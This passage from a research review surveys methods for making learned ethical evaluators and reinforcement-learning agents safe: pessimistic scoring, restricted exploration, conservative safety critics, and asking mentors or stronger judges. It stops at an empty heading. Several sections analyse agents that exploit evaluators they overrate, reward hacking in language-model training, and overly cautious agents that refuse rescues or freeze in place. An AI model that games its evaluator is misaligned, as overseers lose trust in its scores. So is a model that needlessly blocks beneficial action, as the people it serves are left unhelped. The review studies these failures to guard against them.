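Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points for scoring paths. If the starting position scores zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average training path scores zero, the robot tries to find a path like the ones in training. This second option worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. The third option scores each path relative to the other paths available. The researchers expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

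They also acknowledge that their robot avoids unknown good things along with the bad. For example, it would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the solution.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested different levels of caution in a similar grid world. Subtracting the variance of the possible rewards from their average gave the best balance between reward and certainty. When the variance counted 100 times as much, or when the robot planned for the worst of 100 sampled reward functions, the robot in one example preferred to stay near its starting square, a problem known as *blindness to success*.

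Liampas warns that a heavy enough penalty could lead an agent to choose a harmful act whose reward is certain over a good act whose reward is uncertain. For example, an act with a score of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.01 beats one with a score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3 once λ is above about 2.4. A cautious setting of λ can therefore lead to bad behaviour even when the evaluator ranks the two acts correctly.

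### Caution as reversed curiosity

*From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimistic scoring to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. The chosen answer is the one with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ ‖ P(x, y) − T(x, y) ‖²

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to problem x, and T is a list of the reward model's internal features. P is a small network trained to predict those features on typical answers. The method is close to random network distillation with the sign reversed, so a large prediction error lowers the score instead of adding a bonus.

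The predictor trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The second test, BIG-Bench Hard, consists of difficult reasoning tasks and was much less familiar. The table gives the best accuracy at any N and the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection rule | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
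| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline in accuracy. Accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although the text describes it as rising steadily with N. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty reduced the damage from a very poor reward model, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best.

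The strength of the penalty mattered, but it didn't need precise tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The choice of features mattered more. When the predictor had to match a random network, as in the original curiosity method, accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but did slightly worse at choosing answers, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

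Some of the improvement may come from formatting. For one problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. Typical answers to easy mathematics problems tend to be right, so preferring them usually helps. In ethics, the same preference would favour conventional behaviour, which would help only where convention tends to be right.

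The language model did not change during these tests. An agent trained to maximise the penalised score might find acts that the evaluator overrates but the predictor classifies as typical, so the penalty would not apply to them.

### What happens when an agent gets both

A designer might give an agent a novelty bonus to help it learn and an uncertainty penalty to keep it safe. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is just an exploration bonus with its sign flipped. If the bonus and the penalty use the same uncertainty u, the total is

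score + βu − λu = score − (λ − β)u

Only the difference between λ and β affects the agent. In the opening example, the robot takes the familiar route at λ = 1. If it also receives a bonus with β = 0.5, it takes the novel route, as it would with λ = 0.5 and no bonus. If β equals λ, the agent behaves as if it had neither. If β is larger, it seeks out the states the evaluator is least able to judge. This could easily happen by accident if one team tunes the bonus and another tunes the penalty.

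The exploration bonus and the penalty for unfamiliar states don't simply cancel if they measure different things. Suppose the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, and the penalty is 1/√M, where M is the number of similar cases in the evaluator's training data. With one similar case, the bonus and the penalty are both 1 on the first visit. By the hundredth visit, the bonus has fallen to 0.1 and the penalty is still 1. The agent would therefore try unfamiliar things at first and drop them later unless someone added new judgements. This seems better than using a single measure for both, but it doesn't undo any harm the agent caused while exploring.

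### A weak counterexample

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that conservative training can make reward hacking worse. They trained a language model on stored comparisons using direct preference optimisation, with three settings of β, which controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the average score of three reward models as the reward. They measured the damage by adding up how far the reward models' score exceeded the true accuracy. This total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

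Three results can fall in six orders, so a perfect increase would happen by chance one time in six, but Sahoo and colleagues report the trend as statistically significant. β also affected the strength of the restraint during the second stage of training, so the settings differed in more than their starting points.

Their explanation is that conservative training makes the model's responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data, into regions where the reward models disagree and are easier to exploit. But in their own measurements, the average distance from that data fell from about 0.175 at the lowest β to 0.163 at the highest, and the variety of the model's word choices hardly changed. Disagreement among the reward models did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the explanation doesn't account for the increase.

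The experiment doesn't test pessimistic scoring, because the second stage rewarded the average score of the three reward models without subtracting their disagreement. If the result holds up, it would show that a cautious first stage doesn't protect a model that later trains on unpenalised scores.

### Worst cases when doing nothing is harmful

Caution has a low price in Lavaland, where Rob can always go around the lava at the cost of a few steps. Ethical choices don't always include a safe option. Suppose a robot finds someone in the river and has five evaluators, one of which learned that people object to being grabbed:

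| Option | Four evaluators | Fifth evaluator | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the person out | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing, fixed at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing, scored by the evaluators | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If the designer fixes the score for doing nothing at zero, the worst-case rule leaves the person in the water. If the evaluators score inaction like any other option, the rule favours the rescue, even though their scores for the rescue haven't changed. Using the starting position as the reference point here means assuming that doing nothing is never wrong, even though it can seem cautious.

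Comparing regrets is one way to avoid an arbitrary zero. An option's regret under an evaluator is how far its score falls below the best score that evaluator gives any available option. The rescue has a regret of 0.5 under the fifth evaluator and none under the others, while doing nothing has a regret of 2 under four evaluators. Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret therefore means choosing the rescue, and adding a constant to all of one evaluator's scores wouldn't change this. The rule still requires the evaluators to share a scale.

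When inaction always scores zero, the worst-case rule also lets any single evaluator block an action by scoring it below zero. If each evaluator has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking a rescue, the chance that at least one does so is 23% with five evaluators and more than 99% with 100. A designer who added that many for extra safety would have a robot that almost never rescued anyone.

The softer rule, which subtracts λ times the uncertainty from the score, also reduces wrongful approvals and increases wrongful condemnations. At λ = 1, a good act with a score of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.3 drops to 0.4, below a cut-off of 0.5. Like other condemned acts, it then disappears from the logs.

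A designer could separately penalise acts that divide opinion, using the earlier measure p(1 − p). In the crying-baby case, the measure is the same for comforting the baby and for leaving it alone, so the penalty lowers both scores equally and the robot still comforts the baby. The penalty would change the robot's choice only if the designer treated leaving the baby alone as the default and exempted it.

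## Limiting where the agent may explore

With a pessimistic score, an agent may still enter unfamiliar states if the task reward there outweighs the penalty. A restriction on exploration keeps the agent out of those states whatever the reward. If designers could keep an agent within the states covered by its evaluator's training data, the coverage ratio C would at least stay finite, and a test on familiar cases would put some limit on the errors the agent could encounter. Most methods for restricting exploration come from robotics, where they are meant to prevent crashes and falls.

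### Keeping a way back

When Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wrote *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, most exploration methods assumed that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. That assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash. They therefore call an exploration policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could get back to its home state with probability at least δ.

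The definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states isn't enough. Suppose a bridge collapses under a robot in 1% of crossings. A robot that crosses once has a 99% chance of getting across safely, but one that crosses 100 times has about a 37% chance of getting home. The return plan also has to work despite what the agent doesn't know. If the way home is equally likely to be left or right and a wrong turn can't be undone, a route home exists, but the agent has a 50% chance of taking it.

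Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check quickly, so it may reject some safe policies.

The milk robot can drive over a baby and easily return to its starting corner, so this definition counts the trip as safe even though returning doesn't undo the harm. Designers could also require that everything the robot affects can return to its earlier condition. That would rule out hurting the baby, but also harmless actions that can't be undone, such as baking a cake.

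### Expanding a known safe area

Another approach predicts which unvisited states are dangerous. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, start their agent in a small set of states that are already known to be safe. The agent measures a safety value where it goes, and the method assumes that this value changes by at most L per unit of distance. An unvisited state s then counts as safe if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

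l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the safety value at s′, d is the distance between the two states, and h is the lowest acceptable value. If l(s′) is 0.9, h is 0.5 and L is 0.1 per metre, the estimate at s′ is enough to certify every state within 4 metres. The agent also needs a safe path to the new state and a safe path back. It visits the safe state it is most uncertain about among those that might enlarge the set, takes a measurement there and repeats the process.

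If the assumptions hold, the agent will very probably take no unsafe steps and still explore everything it can safely reach. Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on height maps of Mars, where a simulated rover had to avoid climbing slopes steeper than 30 degrees. It explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. When the method didn't require a return path, the rover soon got stuck, and a rover that moved at random attempted an unsafe climb. The successful rover used less cautious settings than the proof requires, so the test is better evidence that the method works in practice than that the guarantee holds.

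These assumptions have changed little in ten years. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, still need a safe starting set and a known value of L. Their method is faster because the time needed to process a new measurement no longer grows with the number of earlier ones. On another map of Mars, exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing with no unsafe moves, while an older method took 10.73 seconds and made one unsafe move. They also report 1,979 certified safe states, against 674 for the older method. But they describe the map as a 40-by-40 grid, which has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct squares.

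### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, manage without a safe starting set or a smoothness assumption. They need only a signal that tells the agent when a catastrophic failure has happened, such as a robot falling over. From these signals they train a safety critic, Q_C(s, a), and deliberately bias its forecasts of failure upwards. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over the states in the agent's record:

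α [ average Q_C over the recorded actions − average Q_C over the policy's current actions ] + ½ (error in the Q update)²

This is conservative Q-learning, except that it raises estimates where conservative Q-learning lowers them. In the earlier record, 90% of the moves go around a blanket and 10% go over it. If the current policy always goes over the blanket, the bracketed term raises the predicted chance of failure for that move by 9α.

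The agent consults the critic before it acts. It draws an action from its policy and accepts it if Q_C is no higher than

(1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous round)

where χ is the highest failure rate the designer will tolerate. Otherwise it draws again. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate was above the limit, the threshold is negative, and no probability can meet it. The agent draws up to 100 actions, and if none passes it takes the one with the lowest estimate. So this rule steers the agent but never stops it. Taking the lowest of 100 estimates also favours actions whose danger the critic underrates.

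The critic's forecasts also enter the policy update as a penalty, which gets heavier while predicted failures exceed the limit. A further rule keeps the KL divergence between successive policies below a small number k, so that the mix of states can't change too much between updates of the critic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's failure rate is at most

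χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2k) γ A / (1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. A is the largest effect, in any state, that one step of the new policy has on the old policy's chance of failure. With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × A. Since a failure rate can't exceed 100% anyway, the bound is useful only if A is tiny or the overestimate is large enough to compensate.

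The tests covered five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or moving it out of a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods and earned about the same or better task rewards. Stricter limits on failure led to fewer failures but slower learning.

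Even with χ set to zero, agents still failed quite a few times. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the critic's errors early in training, and note that an agent learning only from its own experience has to fail a few times before it can recognise failure. Average failure rates fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. Those early failures are acceptable when they only topple blocks in a simulator, but when babies are involved, they are the harm that the restriction was supposed to prevent.

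### A limit in the training objective

As in conservative Q-learning, the push applies only to states in the agent's record. It lowers the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions in those states, which should discourage some actions that lead to unfamiliar states. But it gives no direct protection once the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, because that state enters the record only after the first visit, when any harm from that visit has already happened.

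The extra caution also fades with repetition. In the blanket example, if the agent keeps going over the blanket until 99% of the recorded moves do so, the push on that move falls from 9α to about 0.01α. This is sensible on a physical task, because by then the record shows whether the robot fell. But if nobody has reported the harm to the baby, the record shows thousands of trips without a failure, and the critic learns that the route is safe.

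### Optimistic exploration within pessimistic limits

An exploration bonus and a penalty cancel if both depend on the same uncertainty. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, avoid this by using uncertainty to choose among policies and, separately, to decide which policies are allowed. Their agent learns a set of plausible models of how its environment works. In the exploration phase, it looks for the policy that would take it through the most uncertain states, subject to

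max over plausible models f of cost(π, f) ≤ d

where d is the safety budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and three plausible models predict costs of 2, 3 and 4 for one policy and 1, 5 and 12 for another. The second policy may be more informative, but the agent can't choose it, because one model predicts a cost above 10.

The proof requires smooth dynamics and costs, and an initial set of safe policies. On two simple control tasks, using a type of model close to the theory, the agent incurred no safety costs while exploring. A version without the pessimistic limit did incur safety costs, but the safe agent ended with a lower task reward. For tasks with camera images, the researchers first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without enforcing safety. After that, it still violated its limits, but much less than the comparison methods did.

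*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts with a cautious fallback policy trained in a simulator or on stored data. When the agent proposes an action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking it and then following the fallback, and adds this to the cost so far in the episode. If the sum reaches the budget, the fallback takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action with a forecast of 3 but not one with a forecast of 5.

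The agent practises inside its learned model, where an episode ends whenever the fallback would take over. It then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned, so it benefits from avoiding the fallback only when it can do better by itself. SOOPER stayed within its budget on all the simulated tasks. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended up with about twice the fallback's reward and stayed within the budget throughout. The budget limits the average cost per episode, and the researchers leave limits on particular states to future work.

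*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a plan to be safe under every model in a finite sample. It also replaces the exploration bonus with a constraint on uncertainty, and reports safe exploration in simulation and on real robots.

Most of this work concerns uncertainty about what will happen. For example, As and colleagues assume that the cost function is known. For the milk robot, this would require an evaluator that already judges covered babies correctly. If the evaluator scores crossing the blanket as harmless, every plausible model can predict that the robot will cross it at no cost.

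### Critics that are too cautious

Raising every estimate can leave a critic with little to teach. A policy learns which way to turn from the differences between estimates, and if the critic predicts about the same high cost everywhere, those differences disappear. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, therefore make the upward push stronger where the critic is uncertain, and double it where the predicted cost is above average. They tested this on several simulated tasks. In these two, a car had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 5 per episode:

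| Agent | Goals, reward | Goals, cost | Buttons, reward | Buttons, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 8.74 | 5.36 | 6.20 | 9.50 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 7.54 | 5.65 | 5.12 | 5.96 |
| Conservative safety critic | 8.65 | 5.28 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Uncertainty-weighted critic | 8.84 | 5.05 | 6.38 | 6.01 |

The agent with the new critic earned the highest reward on both tasks. Its reported 40% reduction in violations is relative to the agent with no safety critic. The agent with the conservative critic had a lower cost than the one with the new critic on the button task. On average, all four agents exceeded the limit on both tasks. The differences between the critics are small compared with the variation in the results.

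The new critic's clearest improvement was in predicting how cost changes from place to place. On the goal task, its error was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. This supports the diagnosis that uniform caution blurs the boundary between safe and dangerous places.

The remedy could backfire with an ethical evaluator. The route over a blanket with a baby under it has a low predicted cost, so it would not get the doubled push. Bethell and colleagues also adjust the most uncertain estimates towards those of the most similar situations judged with confidence, and the situation most similar to a blanket with a baby under it is probably an empty blanket.

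### Harmlessness limits for language models

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to applying safe exploration to something like ethics. They train a language model to be more helpful while keeping its average harmlessness above a threshold. The threshold applies to every version of the model used in training, including the slightly altered versions whose responses people compare. Human judgements of harmlessness replace the crash signal, and the safe start is a fine-tuned model that already meets the threshold.

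Training maximises

helpfulness + η Σᵢ log(marginᵢ)

where marginᵢ is how far the model is above harmlessness threshold i, and η sets the strength of the second term. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, and its pull away from the boundary is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.01 as at 0.1. Chen and colleagues use a cautious estimate of each margin and limit each update so that no margin can shrink by more than half.

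They also assume a kind of smoothness, which is that a small change in the model's parameters makes only a small change in the probability of each response. Average harmlessness then changes gradually too, even if one response is harmless and a nearly identical one is terrible, so they don't need to assume that similar situations are morally similar.

The language-model experiment adjusted only eight parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and the estimated margin stayed positive throughout three runs. A standard method reached a helpfulness score of 2.94, but 43.5% of its intermediate versions fell below the threshold.

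In the experiment, 256 simulated judges answered each question, so 300 updates at the stated batch sizes require about 157 million answers. In the theory, halving the permitted shortfall in helpfulness multiplies the leading term in the number of human judgements by 256. Using a reward model instead of people could cost less, but the guarantee would then apply to harmlessness as the reward model scores it, including any scoring mistakes. The experiment couldn't reveal such mistakes, because the same model simulated the judges and measured the final harmlessness.

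The limit also applies to an average harmlessness score. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so if every episode is a single response, one catastrophic response in 1,000 lowers the average by at most 0.001. A model with a margin of 0.025 could produce 25 catastrophic responses per 1,000 and still meet the threshold.

### What could replace the assumptions in ethics

Human judgement is the obvious replacement for a crash signal. Designers might prefer to use the moral classifier's verdicts, which cost far less, and a critic trained on them could help an agent avoid rooms where the classifier would flag every option as wrong. But the critic would learn to predict what the classifier flags, and the classifier never flags the route over the blanket. Simulator records can reveal harms that designers thought to include, but nothing can replace the crash signal for a wrong that nobody notices or reports.

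It is easier to find one safe routine for an agent to start from than to find safe behavior for every situation. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) recommends that a system prefer solutions people have approved before, or ones it has good reason to think permissible. If it has neither, it should choose a robustly permissible alternative, which may be inaction "in cases where this is safe", or ask people for help. A delivery routine that reviewers have watched for months would be a reasonable fallback on ordinary streets.

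*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) penalises departures from a baseline action, and its safety result assumes that the baseline causes no loss in any state. When someone has fallen into the river, neither standing still nor continuing with the delivery meets that condition. No single fallback is acceptable in every situation, so designers would again need moral judgement to know when each one applies.

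The assumption that scores change smoothly across situations is the hardest to replace. Suppose driving over a blanket should score 0.9 if nothing is under it and 0 if a baby is, and the camera images of the two scenes are 0.01 apart on some scale. Then L, the most the score can change per unit of distance, must be at least 90. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the agent can infer from a state that scores 0.9 only that states within 0.0044 of it are safe, so the safe set hardly grows. A better measure of distance would put the two scenes far apart, but a designer would need to know already that what lies under a blanket matters in order to build it.

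Chen and colleagues' assumption about the model's parameters avoids this problem and could also hold for an ethical agent. With it, designers can predict how a small update will affect average harmlessness, as long as people keep judging what each version does. They can't use it to establish that an action is safe in a particular situation nobody has judged, such as whether the milk robot should cross the next blanket.

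## Asking for judgements and retraining the evaluator

An agent can ask a person or a stronger model about an unfamiliar case, and designers can train the evaluator on the answer. Unlike detection, pessimistic scoring and restricted exploration, this changes the evaluator. It could correct the score for driving over a covered baby, if the agent asks about that case and the person or model can answer.

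### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent with a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. At each step the agent either chooses an action or lets the mentor choose. Each choice has a payoff μ, which is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product

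μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent whose payoff (its chance of avoiding catastrophe) is 99.99% at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through all the steps minus its own. The agent never observes the payoffs, because it sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

The first result is that if the rate of asking falls towards zero as T grows, the regret approaches 1 in some problems. In these problems, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

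The proof divides possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps and can ask 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in those and is wrong in about half of them. Even if a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average, the agent's chance of completing all million steps without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

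This argument only works if the mentor's choices follow no learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the rate of asking can both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of choices. The class of rules "stop if the obstacle is taller than h" has a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated on a few cases. If an adversary can pick each situation, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

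The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It also asks whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

That second limit relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

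| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

An action the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. If L = 1, making 50 mistakes, each at a distance of 0.0001 from an earlier answer, adds at most half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

The agent needs a reliable measure of distance between situations, though it doesn't need to know L. If the mentor once drove over an empty blanket, a blanket with a baby under it may look like a close match, in which case the agent won't ask the mentor.

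### Irreversible environments

The 2024 result counts only catastrophes, not how much useful work the agent does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for the agent to maximise in a world without resets. In its example of the difficulty, the agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which without help.

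They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, including reward from places the agent never reached. The proof starts with a learner that receives the right answer after every step, converts it into one that receives answers only when it asks, and then adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations. Finally, it shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much per step as the mentor.

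The agent gradually becomes self-sufficient, but the guarantee allows this to happen very slowly. The limit on the rate of asking shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in the description of a state. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
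| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good summary might need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and it assumes that distances can be measured perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. They expect that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

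### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that asks questions and plans pessimistically. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world, then keeps models in order from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a level β. With β = 0.95 and four models at 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, it keeps the first three. It then looks for the plan with the best worst case across the models it kept.

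To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, the mentor takes over for that step. The mentor also takes over if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

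Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event E, subject to a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise. The agent will never be the first to cause E, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives no reward from then on. No observation can rule this world out before E happens, so with a high enough β the agent keeps it among the worlds it plans for. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either picks a better plan or defers. The designers don't need to describe E or think of it in advance.

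However, if w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 99.999999%. The agent would have to plan for an enormous number of possible worlds, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

This pessimism also has two problems for ethical use. A robot's first rescue is unprecedented too, so pessimism holds the robot back unless the mentor steps in. The protection also applies only until an event has happened once. Suppose the mentor drives over a blanket without knowing there is a baby under it, and the evaluator gives the usual reward. That reward rules out the imaginary world in which hurting a covered baby ends all reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will avoid doing the same.

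### Asking about imagined behaviour

The agents described so far ask about the situation they are in, which is too late if reaching that situation caused the harm. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), a method for asking about hypothetical behaviour beforehand.

It starts with recorded movements, which train a model of where episodes begin and what each action does. A program then uses this dynamics model to invent a sequence of states and actions τ, searching for the one with the highest value of

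J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful a person's judgement of the sequence would be, and p is how likely the sequence is under the dynamics model. With λ at zero, the program can produce scenes that no one can interpret, while with a very large λ it produces only ordinary behaviour.

A person labels each step of the invented sequence as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of classifiers trains on the labels, and its average prediction becomes the reward model. The program invents new sequences using the updated ensemble, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent acts in the real environment only after this cycle ends. It uses the dynamics model to plan ahead and the reward model to compare plans.

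Each round contains four kinds of query. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe what they looked like in a driving game once the reward model had finished training:

| What the query maximises | Purpose | Example from the driving game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Settle uncertain cases | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
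| Predicted reward | Find behaviour the model overrates | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Predicted reward with its sign reversed | Collect examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from sequences already labelled | Cover a wide range of behaviour | The car stays still |

The query for low rewards could also help with actions that the model wrongly scores as bad. A robot that has learned not to touch people produces no rescues for anyone to review, but ReQueST can generate a hypothetical one because the model gives it a low score.

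Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to explain the search for disagreement. A train is heading towards some people, and diverting it would harm others. Suppose that in every training example, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people. A reward function that minimises the number of people harmed and one that forbids actively harming anyone then agree on every example. They disagree only when the current track has more people and the other track isn't empty. ReQueST can search for this rare case, as long as some members of the ensemble happen to disagree about it.

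In a navigation test, agents started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during testing. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap, though it reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of test runs. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time because they had quickly found the goal in training and never learned about the trap. In the driving game, the ReQueST agent's reward peaked near 1,700, while rewards for the other methods stayed below 1,000.

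The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how well people would label strange imagined scenes. The dynamics model also learned from random movements, which could do harm in a real nursery, although Reddy and colleagues say it could in principle learn from safe demonstrations instead. If none of the recordings shows anything under a blanket, the model is unlikely to generate a scene with a baby under one.

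### Preferences with reasons

Generating the queries takes a lot of computing. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a real person used ReQueST in the same driving game, and each 50-step sequence took more than three minutes to generate. The version that performed best needed 75 sequences, so the person spent about four hours waiting and another 102 minutes labelling.

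The paper's own method, DROPJ, instead lets the person drive inside the learned simulator for five minutes and deliberately visit unsafe states. The person then compares pairs of short clips from those drives. Comparing 500 pairs took 66 minutes.

The person also gives a reason for each preference. If one clip is safe and the other is unsafe, the reward model trains towards a 100% preference for the safe one. If both are safe and the person likes one better, the target is 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points, while a 100% target pushes the lead up without limit, so safety counts for more than driving style.

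With reasons, the car slowed down for bends and left the road significantly less often than with preferences alone, but it earned significantly less reward than one of the two preference-only versions. In a harder game with potholes and other cars, changing the target for one hazard sometimes affected another. For example, when Kazantzidis and colleagues gave less weight to collisions, other cars pushed the agent's car into potholes more often.

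The agent trained entirely inside the simulator, so it did no damage while learning. But the simulator had to learn from 600 real episodes, some with deliberate mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest collecting such examples under controlled conditions, for instance by having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Harmless versions of many moral wrongs are harder to think of.

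### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

People can't answer millions of questions during training, but another model might be able to. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send difficult comparisons to a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. On a hard test of subtle differences in content, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, but this kind of judge takes many times longer to answer.

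Xu and colleagues' own reward model compares two responses at a time and calculates its uncertainty as

u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ)

φ is a list of features of the pair, Σ is small in directions where the training data is plentiful, and λ sets the scale. A familiar pair has a u close to 1. If u is above a threshold, the judge decides, and otherwise the reward model does. The measure leaves out uncertainty from divided preferences, because a stronger judge can't remove that.

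Routing pairs to the judge by uncertainty gave more accurate preferences than routing the same number at random, and it produced better language models after training. If the judge costs 100 times as much per pair as the reward model and receives 10% of the pairs, routing costs 11% as much as sending every pair to the judge.

A moral evaluator could use the same arrangement, but it would miss two kinds of error. If the evaluator is wrong but confident, the case never reaches the judge. And if the judge sees only a log entry recording that the robot moved one square forward, it has no more information about the baby than the evaluator does. The judge's verdicts may also depend on the format of the question, as verdicts did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests.

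### Relabelling the agent's own behaviour

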